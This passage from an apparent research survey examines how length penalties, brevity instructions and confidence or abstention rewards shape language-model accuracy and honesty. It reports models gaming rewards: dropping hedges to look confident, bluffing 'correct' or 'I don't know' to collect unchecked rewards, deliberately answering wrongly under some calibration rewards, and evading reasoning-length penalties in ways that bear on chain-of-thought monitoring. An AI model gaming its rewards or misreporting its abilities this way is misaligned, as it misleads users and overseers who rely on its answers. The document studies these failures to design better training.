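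The two rewards may still encourage similar behaviour. In the debating study, participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If raters prefer answers that seem to teach them something, a reward model trained on their choices could favour additional claims whether or not they are true. That would fit the earlier finding that longer explanations make readers more confident without making them better judges. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments trained a model on preferences for everyday answers and counted its claims before and after training.

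The effects of claims and length are also hard to separate, because longer answers usually contain more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the two together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Limiting their AI's words also didn't reduce its claims by the same proportion. The limited AI's messages were less than a fifth as long as the unlimited version's, but it made about a third as many claims. Based on the average number of replies and words per reply, that is roughly one claim every 30 words, compared with about one every 50.

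## What happens when answers are simply made shorter

To limit the debating AI, researchers changed only its prompt and the timing of its replies. Developers can also make brevity part of training, for example by penalizing the model for each token it writes. Most of these methods shorten answers, but in one experiment a length penalty also made a model more confident and more often wrong. The usual tests of such penalties would have missed this.

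### Ways to shorten answers

The cheapest method is an instruction such as "answer briefly" in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. Other methods change the training. The simplest subtracts a fixed price λ from the reward for every token:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · |y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer

Simply making answers shorter treats a necessary warning the same as a paragraph of filler. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model. The reward model produces two scores, and their sum has to predict the judges' choices. Training pushes one score to follow length as closely as possible and the other to ignore it. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the other. If better answers in the data also tend to be longer, discarding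 the length score may also discard some information about quality.

DPO has no separate reward to correct, but Park and colleagues (2024) showed that the penalty can go into its formula. If the policy is to maximise r − λ|y| instead of r, solving for r gives the usual β · log(π/π₀) plus λ|y|. Training then minimises

−log σ(β · log(π/π₀)(chosen) − β · log(π/π₀)(rejected) + λ(|chosen| − |rejected|))

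The last term attributes part of the judge's preference to length. If λ = 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the formula gives the chosen answer a σ(1) ≈ 73% chance of winning at the start of training, when the first two terms are zero. The push towards that answer is proportional to the remaining 27%, compared with 50% in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer were 100 tokens shorter than the rejected one, the push would be proportional to 73%.

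*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares length rules published by developers of reasoning models. DAPO, a training recipe for these models, applies no penalty until a response comes near a maximum length, then raises the penalty steadily up to that maximum. The rule for Kimi k1.5 compares the lengths of responses to the same problem. Among correct responses, the shortest gets a bonus and the longest gets a penalty of the same size. A wrong response can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short.

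### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

In GRPO, subtracting even a tiny length penalty from the reward teaches a model to give up quickly on problems it can't solve, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a maths problem, of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. Without a penalty, all four get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty per token, the rewards differ only by length, and the division scales these differences to the same size however small the penalty is. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, from the shortest answer to the longest.

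Li and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty cut length rapidly and damaged performance at every strength they tried. Training with the Kimi k1.5 rule collapsed in their hands. Their alternative, GR3 (group relative reward rescaling), multiplies the reward R by a factor that shrinks with length:

R′ = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

Here ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. With α = 0.33, the value they chose, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one twice as long keeps 60%, and one half as long keeps 86%. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 gets 0 at any length, so giving up quickly earns nothing. Each answer is compared only with others to the same prompt, so a question that needs a long answer can still get one.

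The method needs rewards that are never negative, since shrinking a negative score would help a long, bad answer. For chat, Li and colleagues compared each answer's reward-model score with that of a reference answer and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1. They used a short trial to choose the largest α at which a typical good answer (one with the group's top reward and average length) almost never scored below the group's mean.

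The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests on which a language model judges the answers.

| | Qwen3-8B score | Tokens per answer | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 66.6 | 1,139 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 85.8 | 2,374 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 85.9 | 1,377 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's answers. GR3 barely changed their length and reached a slightly higher score, so the extra thousand tokens added nothing to the judge's score. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO lowered the smaller model's score from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. GR3 raised the score to 44.1 with answers of 859 tokens.

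GR3 also did well on competition maths, where most of the tokens are reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.1% on the 2024 AIME problems with 7,923 tokens per response, against 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. On one coding benchmark it scored slightly lower than GRPO, at 41.6 against 42.4. Cruder length rules reduced accuracy more. In tests on maths, a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens gave 32.5% accuracy on the AIME problems, against 41.0% for ordinary GRPO. A rule that penalised length only in correct responses lowered accuracy on an easier test from 87.2% to 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on its setting.

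These results show that much of the length training adds is unnecessary for the scores developers usually track. But the chat scores measure a judge's preferences, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the shorter chat answers were factually correct or suitably cautious.

### Telling a model to be brief

Two studies seem to disagree on whether instructing models to be brief makes their answers more accurate. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) questioned 17 language models about stories from satirical websites and misleading forum posts in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. One answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni.

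Each model gave about 430 answers under neutral prompts and about 446 under prompts that asked for a short answer, such as "answer the question in a few words". Three of the 17 models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also graded the answers by majority vote. If the question assumed an invented event, a model passed by answering that the event never happened or that it knew of no such event. If the question was sensible and the falsehood was only in the satirical answer, any other answer passed, even a wrong one.

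Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini showed no significant change.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that models asked to be brief leave out the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim. A model can name a country in one word but needs a sentence or two to explain that the story is satire. They did not test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because "no such plan exists" is only four words long and would have passed. A request for a few words may also imply that a simple factual answer exists.

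Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that brevity makes large models much more accurate. He first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks and picked out 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then gave these problems to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt. The control prompts mostly gave only the problem. The brief prompts asked, for example, for a maths solution in under 50 words, or for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The third kind asked for the answer alone. In the table, the small models' accuracy under the brief and answer-only prompts is calculated from the gaps Hakim reports.

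| | Control | Brief | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Small models | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |

The large models gained 26.3 percentage points in accuracy when prompted for brevity, but this figure is hard to interpret because Hakim selected problems that large models had got wrong and small models had got right. Almost any change to a prompt's wording will alter some answers, and when most of a model's answers are wrong, more of the changes will be improvements. For the small models, the same effect would reduce accuracy, which did fall under both shorter prompts. The experiment needed another condition with a reworded prompt that didn't ask for brevity. Hakim himself calls the reduction in the gap between small and large models an upper bound, because the gap was unusually wide for the large models he tested.

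Scoring may also explain part of the gain. The program that marked multiple-choice answers looked for a letter and counted an answer as wrong if it found none. Only the brief prompt asked for a letter, so a large model that explained the right option in prose could have been marked wrong under the control prompt, then right under the brief one. A manual check of 200 random responses found the program right 98.5% of the time, but its errors would tend to be more common among the problems selected because large models failed them.

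The reading comprehension results fit this suspicion. The control prompt already asked for only "yes" or "no", and this was the only benchmark where the gap between small and large models did not shrink, going from 23.5 to 24.3 points. However, an appendix lists a modest gain for the large models on it. Hakim instead argues that combining sentences from a passage takes some elaboration, so cutting that elaboration causes errors.

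Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence about brevity in general. The 115 problems are 7.7% of the total, so a gain of 26.3 points on them adds about 2 points to overall accuracy. Hakim did not try brief prompts on the remaining problems, where a loss of just over 2 points would cancel that gain.

Differences in the questions help reconcile the two studies. Hakim's problems had a correct answer that fits in a letter, a number or one word, so a model lost nothing by omitting the rest. Many of the questions from Le Jeune and colleagues had no correct answer of the kind requested, so the model had to challenge the question. The studies also differed in how much room they gave the model to answer. Hakim's brief prompts left room for a short calculation or a reason, and when he removed that room, the large models lost 4.8 of the points they had gained.

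Le Jeune and colleagues also deliberately left out reasoning models. A model that does not reason before it answers has to reason in the answer itself, so an instruction to be brief shortens the reasoning too. A current reasoning model could recognise the satire first and then reply in one sentence. This may remove much of the problem, but neither study tested it.

### What a length penalty did to confidence and accuracy

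An instruction lasts for one conversation, while a penalty in training changes the model's habits. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on general chat prompts, using a Skywork reward model and β = 0.02, and subtracted a price from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100

The experiment used length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At λ = 8, an extra 25 tokens lowered an answer's score by 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer would have to be good enough to win 88% of comparisons without the penalty to offset that deduction.

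| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty reduced length by a sixth, as intended. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, the share of wrong answers rose from 44% to 59%. The model also stated more confidence, and its confidence became less reliable as a sign of which answers were right. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence at the original model's level, so the penalty caused these changes.

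Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. The model may have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at producing it unprompted, although the experiment doesn't establish this. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty was harmless.

The rise in confidence may occur because dropping a hedge raises the reward in two ways. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" takes about a dozen tokens, so omitting it reduces the length penalty by nearly a point at λ = 8. Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models also give lower scores to answers containing that phrase. When a developer removes one bias from a reward, optimisation exploits another that remains, a general pattern that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

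The evidence comes from one small model, one reward model and the simplest kind of penalty. GR3 might do better, since it doesn't reward a worthless answer for being short. But it also gives a good answer a higher reward if its expression of doubt is removed. Li and colleagues used a reward model from the same Skywork series, and their chat benchmarks would not have shown whether confidence and accuracy had shifted in the same way.

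### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal this

Developers usually test a correction to a reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. They check whether the corrected scores still rank the better answer first and no longer depend on length. But training on the corrected reward changes what the policy writes, and its new answers may include kinds that were rare in the test set. A reward model can therefore score every test answer correctly and still lead the policy to write confident, wrong answers.

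Lamparth and colleagues prove that better scoring of the stored answers can't solve this, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set but different starting models. All four give identical test results. After training, however, the correction succeeds cleanly in one case and succeeds but shifts another bias in a second. It makes the answers worse in the other two, by shifting a bias in one and removing too much in the other.

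Their construction gives the reward equal weight on length, on a second irrelevant feature and on true quality. The correction removes the weight on length. For any other feature, the effect on the trained model's average is then

change in the feature = −(its covariance with length in the starting model's answers) / β

If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, with a covariance of 0.5 between length and quality, removing the reward for length at β = 1 lowers average quality by 0.5. If its longer answers tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5, the same correction raises average quality by 0.5. Length and quality are unrelated in the test set, so no calculation on that set can distinguish the two cases. If the second feature is stated confidence, a starting model whose longer answers are more accurate and less confident would reproduce the pattern in the Llama experiment.

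*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods for detecting invented answers, using two small models and three sets of factual questions. It found that simple measures of answer length identified wrong answers about as well as some sophisticated detectors. This is only a correlation, but it means that pushing models to change the length of their answers will probably also affect accuracy.

The remedy is to check the policy's outputs after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward in best-of-N selection or a short training run, then measuring correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Good results on these measures don't rule out problems in features that weren't measured. Developers should repeat the test with at least two starting models of different origin, because the same correction can help one and harm another. They should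 also report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the rewards, since larger rewards have the same effect as a smaller β.

The existing evidence is thin by this standard. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preference rewards and found that none reported enough to show a bias had gone without another taking its place. In five of them, including the length-corrected version of DPO, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better results from the resulting policy but did not measure side effects across a stated set of biases. The rest did not measure the policy's true quality.

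They also retested a published correction that estimates how a reward model's score varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all AlpacaEval answers together, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four of the newer reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. On grade-school maths problems, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points.

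### Agreeing takes fewer words

A length penalty could also strengthen a bias toward sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0).

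This makes sense, because people told "you did nothing wrong" rarely ask for reasons, while polite criticism usually comes with some. At four or five characters per token, 124.5 characters are roughly 25 to 30 tokens. With the penalty from the Llama experiment at λ = 8, an endorsement would start at least 2 points ahead.

That calculation combines figures from different models and prompts, so it shows only that the incentive could be large. In the Llama experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave way to users. The association with length also depended on the form of the answer, and the researchers found no reliable link when they asked separately for a yes-or-no verdict. A developer who adds a length penalty should therefore measure sycophancy in open-ended answers, where disagreeing takes more words.

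### Shorter reasoning and shorter answers

Many length penalties count every token a model produces, including the reasoning before the answer. Shorter reasoning takes less compute, but people also read the reasoning to see how a model reached its answer or to catch misbehaviour. Researchers therefore ask whether shortened reasoning stays faithful, meaning that it reflects what determines the answer, and whether a separate monitor can still use it to detect problems.

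The findings so far conflict. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of shortening reasoning across three models and concludes that harm is not inevitable. It cites one earlier study in which penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, although the models learned to lower the count by reasoning in Chinese, which may have worked because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Another study predicted that length penalties would make monitoring harder and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length.

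A developer can shorten a model's answers without shortening its reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a verbosity setting for the answer, with low, medium and high levels, and a separate setting for how much the model reasons. An explicit request, such as one for a five-paragraph essay, overrides the verbosity setting. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for answers that are thorough but efficient and treats redundant text as a waste of the user's time and the developer's money. A developer can keep the reasoning setting constant, ask the same false-premise questions at each verbosity level, and count how often shorter answers omit the correction.

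## Rewards for correct answers, confidence and "I don't know"

Most verifiable rewards give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Under such a reward, an unsure model scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know, however short its answers are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

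### Why guessing pays

Some of these errors begin in pretraining. To write only true statements, a model would also have to be good at telling them from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling the two apart. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

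A finished system doesn't have to make these errors. A program that looks up a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Later training could teach a language model to abstain similarly, but the benchmarks developers compete on discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains an invented fact.

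OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, shows the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

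### The abstention threshold

The obvious remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is above zero exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. Ordinary grading sets λ = 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. On SimpleQA, a penalty of λ = 1 would give o4-mini −51 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4, both worse than the 0 they would get by always abstaining.

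Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold t in the instructions, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Some human exams have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The size of the penalty affects whether a model scores better by guessing or by abstaining when it is unsure, and stating the threshold lets one model adapt to different penalties. The proposal rests on an argument about incentives, and it is not yet clear whether new scoring rules would change what developers train.

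In 2025, Wei, Yang and colleagues proposed TruthRL, which includes the penalty in the training reward. It trains with GRPO and λ = 1, so a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. They report that it produced 28.9% fewer hallucinations and a 21.1% higher truthfulness score than ordinary reinforcement learning on four benchmarks of factual knowledge.

Following the threshold is best for a model that can estimate p on each question. Training rewards this behaviour but doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, and a model that is 90% sure of answers that are right half the time will keep giving them.

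### One model for many thresholds

A fixed λ also fits only one level of risk. Someone brainstorming quiz questions might accept a 50% confidence threshold, while someone checking a drug interaction would want a much higher one. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt specified. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because the model made about the same number of errors at every threshold. Other researchers had suggested that one model might lack the capacity to serve every level of risk.

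He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the same step that magnifies tiny length penalties. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. Each wrong answer earns −1 at t = 50% and −9 at t = 90%. Before the division, each abstention has an advantage of 0.75 at t = 50% and 6.75 at t = 90%. After the division, both advantages are 1.73, so the larger penalty for errors no longer affects the training signal. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

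Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. That creates a new difficulty, since penalties near t = 100% grow without limit and can swamp everything else the model is learning. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵏ. Answering then earns on average

(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹ · (p − t)

For any k this is positive exactly when p > t, so raising k shrinks the numbers without changing the rule. Training starts at k = 0 to keep the contrast between thresholds strong, then raises k steadily to 1 for stability.

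On eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 19% of questions when the threshold t was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The versions trained with the older method and with TruthRL behaved almost the same at every threshold, which is expected for TruthRL because it trains for a single threshold.

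Across the eight benchmarks pooled together, wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers fell from about 55% to 41%. The model thus lost almost one right answer for every error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile under the stricter threshold, which implies a penalty of nine points per error, but not under the looser one, which implies a tenth of a point. Only 81% of the answers it gave were right, well short of the 90% set by the stricter prompt, so users can't treat the requested threshold as a guarantee.

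### Paying for stated confidence

Abstaining also withholds information. If the threshold is 75%, the reader never sees an answer that the model has a 60% chance of getting right. The alternative is to have the model give its answer with a confidence c between 0 and 1, and to reward it for how closely c matches the chance that the answer is right. Training can build on existing ability, since the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although reinforcement learning made it less so.

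The standard reward for a forecast is the Brier score, −(c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model whose answer has probability p of being right earns the most, on average, by stating c = p. It then scores

−p(1 − p)

This reward encourages a model to state its confidence honestly when the answer is fixed, but the model also chooses the answer. If its best attempt has a 70% chance of being correct and it states a confidence of 0.7, it scores −0.21 on average. If it instead writes an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of 0, it scores 0, the highest possible score. A reward for calibration alone can therefore teach a model to give answers it knows are wrong.

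Damani and colleagues avoided this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) with a method called RLCR, which adds 1 point for a right answer. A calibrated model now earns on average

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The honest attempt at p = 0.7 earns 0.49, the deliberate error still earns 0, and the reward rises with p. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with this method, while accuracy stayed about the same.

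*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which weightings of the two parts are safe. If the Brier score counts double, a calibrated model with probability p of being correct earns p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model would then do its best on easy questions and deliberately get hard ones wrong. Weights up to 1 on the Brier score are safe. A logarithmic score used alone has the same flaw as the Brier score. Tan and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and HotpotQA questions, and report that this selective cheating appears on practical datasets under the unsafe rewards, while the safe ones resist it. Damani and colleagues had also tried unsafe rewards, but found no clear evidence of it.

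RLCR and the abstention threshold are closely related. A model that states a confidence c can be treated as taking a series of tests, one for each threshold t, and answering only those with t below c. On each test it earns 1 if right and loses t/(1 − t) if wrong. If the test with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward. Stating 60% confidence is then the same as answering wherever the threshold is below 60% and abstaining elsewhere. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weighting of the thresholds produces a reward that gives no incentive for deliberate errors, provided that the totals are finite.

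A developer can use the weights to decide which mistakes to penalize. Under RLCR's reward, a wrong answer loses 0.64 points at 80% confidence and 0.98 at 99%. Another safe reward in the comparison gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the same two errors lose about 0.81 and 3.6 points. Models trained with rewards of the second kind tended to understate their confidence relative to the others, which may be acceptable where a confident error does serious harm.

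A model's stated confidence helps a reader decide which answers to check, but it is hard to verify. One wrong answer given at 80% confidence doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated. Judging that requires a long record of answers, which few users keep.

### When only one verdict can be checked

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing whether the answer was right. In many tasks a program can confirm one verdict but not the other. If the verdict is that a piece of code has a bug, and the model gives an input on which it fails, a developer can confirm the bug by running the code on that input. If the verdict is that the code is correct, passing the tests doesn't prove it, because the tests may have missed a bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when training rewards both verdicts.

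One of their programs is meant to compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9. A model that answers "buggy" and supplies this input earns r. A model that answers "correct" earns b on any program, because the reward doesn't check that verdict. It can therefore bluff on a buggy program and be certain of b, whereas an honest attempt earns r only if the counterexample works.

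Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work. Honesty earns pr on average and the bluff earns b, so honesty should survive training if

pr/b > 1

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a 3-billion-parameter coding model that started with p = 0.735. They set b to 0.3 and varied r. With these values of p and b, honesty earned a higher average reward once r exceeded about 0.41. They trained the model with a form of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, then asked it for verdicts on 337 buggy programs and 337 correct ones.

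| r | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

Just below the threshold, the model stopped reporting bugs within 20 training steps and never resumed. At a ratio of 1.25, its bug reporting also fell to zero, but then began to recover and was still improving when training stopped after 100 steps.

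The temporary collapse comes from the correct programs. Training reinforces the verdict "correct" on those programs, which makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct too. To first order, honesty rises at a given moment only if pr/b exceeds 1 + κ, where p now gives most weight to the programs the model is still uncertain about and κ measures this effect of the correct programs. For both code models in the study, 1 + κ started near 2.1. As the model's verdicts on the correct programs settle, κ shrinks and the threshold falls back towards 1. When the researchers left the correct programs out of training, the collapse disappeared, and the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy by step 10. By step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

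Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily does similar damage. At a ratio of 3, the coding model found 93% of the bugs but also called more than half of the sound programs buggy, and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, did so for nearly half. With both kinds of program weighted equally, the coding model gave the right verdict 73% of the time before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Bottman and Oblomkov define a model's honesty as the share of bad programs it reports, but at the highest ratio much of the gain in that measure comes from the model calling programs buggy whether or not they are.

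The title refers to what happens slightly below the threshold. Training rewards counterexamples that work, so the model gets better at finding them and p rises. If p rises fast enough, honesty can start to earn more than bluffing before bluffing has replaced it. The experiments used logic puzzles in which the model had to say whether a fact followed from a set of rules. At pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs, ending between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, an honest verdict earned r at random, with the same average reward at the start but no check on the proof, and honesty collapsed in all four. At pr/b = 0.80, honesty collapsed even in the runs with a real check.

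This suggests giving a large reward for verified honesty at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, models trained this way were 78–82% honest at the end of training, compared with 20–47% for models trained at that ratio from the start.

The collapsed models still distinguished true cases from false ones internally. The researchers had fitted a linear probe to the original puzzle model's internal activations, and it still ranked true and false cases correctly 92–99% of the time in the collapsed versions. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, a probe did little better than guessing on a model trained with RLHF. The tasks and probes differ too much to say why, so it would be rash to assume that a probe will work on every model that bluffs.

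The evidence is limited to models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and each row of the code table comes from a single run. Still, no run above the threshold ended in collapse in any of the seven settings tested, and a developer can measure p before training.

### "I don't know" as the bluff

One of those seven settings was abstention on grade-school maths problems, with the reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Adding λ to all three rewards, which makes them 1 + λ, 0 and λ, changes nothing because GRPO compares each answer with the group's average. "I don't know" then always gets λ without any check, just as "correct" got b in the code task, while an attempt gets 1 + λ only if it succeeds. The condition pr/b > 1 becomes p(1 + λ)/λ > 1, which is the abstention threshold again.

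"I don't know" can therefore be a bluff. A program can compare an answer with the reference, but no program can check whether the model was really unable to answer. A model that could solve a problem but says "I don't know" is rewarded for misreporting what it can do.

Bottman and Oblomkov used a model that solved 70.1% of the training problems, which puts the critical penalty at 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. At a quarter of the critical penalty, the model abstained on 1–3% of new problems. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy rose above the 75% required at that penalty early in training.

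The model answered nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on its overall success rate, when in theory it should have attempted the problems it could solve and declined the rest. It was somewhat selective only at the intermediate penalty, where it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the others. A penalty that works well on easy questions may therefore lead a model to decline nearly all hard ones, and a low error rate after training doesn't show that the model has learned which answers to trust.

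This is the main objection to rewarding abstention, and there is evidence of it in factual questions too. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took questions to which a Llama model had said "I don't know" and sampled more responses to each one. When the model did answer, it was mostly wrong on many of the questions, but it was right more than half the time on others and nearly always right on some.

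Their method sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. It uses the right and wrong answers among the model's other attempts to calculate q, the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%, and gives an abstention 0.5 · (2q − 1) points. If three of four answers were right, q is about 0.19 and abstaining scores −0.31. If three of four were wrong, q is about 0.81 and abstaining scores 0.31. The reward for an answer also depends on how well the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, matches the result. Across three datasets and two models, the method reduced calibration error by an average of 30.8%, and the researchers report more accurate answers and fewer hallucinations than with competing methods.

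The remedy doesn't work in the worst case of over-abstention, when a model has collapsed into abstaining every time. All its responses then earn the same reward, so training can't get it to answer again.

An abstention is also easier to judge if it comes with a reason. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) addresses questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. The model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that it also named what is missing. On answerable questions, the model loses 1 point for saying "I don't know" but gets no penalty for a wrong answer.

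The extra 0.7 makes the abstention checkable, since a reader can look at the question and see that y has no value. The researchers report that their 3-billion-parameter model came close to much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions while keeping its performance on the rest. But the reward requires each question to be labeled as answerable or unanswerable. On answerable questions, it brings back a stronger incentive to guess, because a model that lacks the fact does better with an invented answer than with "I don't know".

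### Results on tests that penalise errors

Some newer benchmarks penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, asks 6,000 factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This is the rule with λ = 1, and a model that always abstains scores 0. At launch only three models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, scored 13. It led because it got more questions right than its rivals, about 54%, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time. It would have scored above 30 if it had abstained on half of the questions it got wrong.

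These models have since had successors, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. They do show that a model's levels of knowledge and caution can differ widely, which ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal.

Training the model may not be the best way to add that caution. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches using the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B. One used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that each of the model's answers was right. The system showed an answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold. The main test used thresholds of 65% and 85% for both approaches.

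Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains. The selector did better on TriviaQA than a simpler filter based on the original model's own judgement of its answers:

| | Original model's filter | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Errors among those answers | 23.0% | 14.5% |

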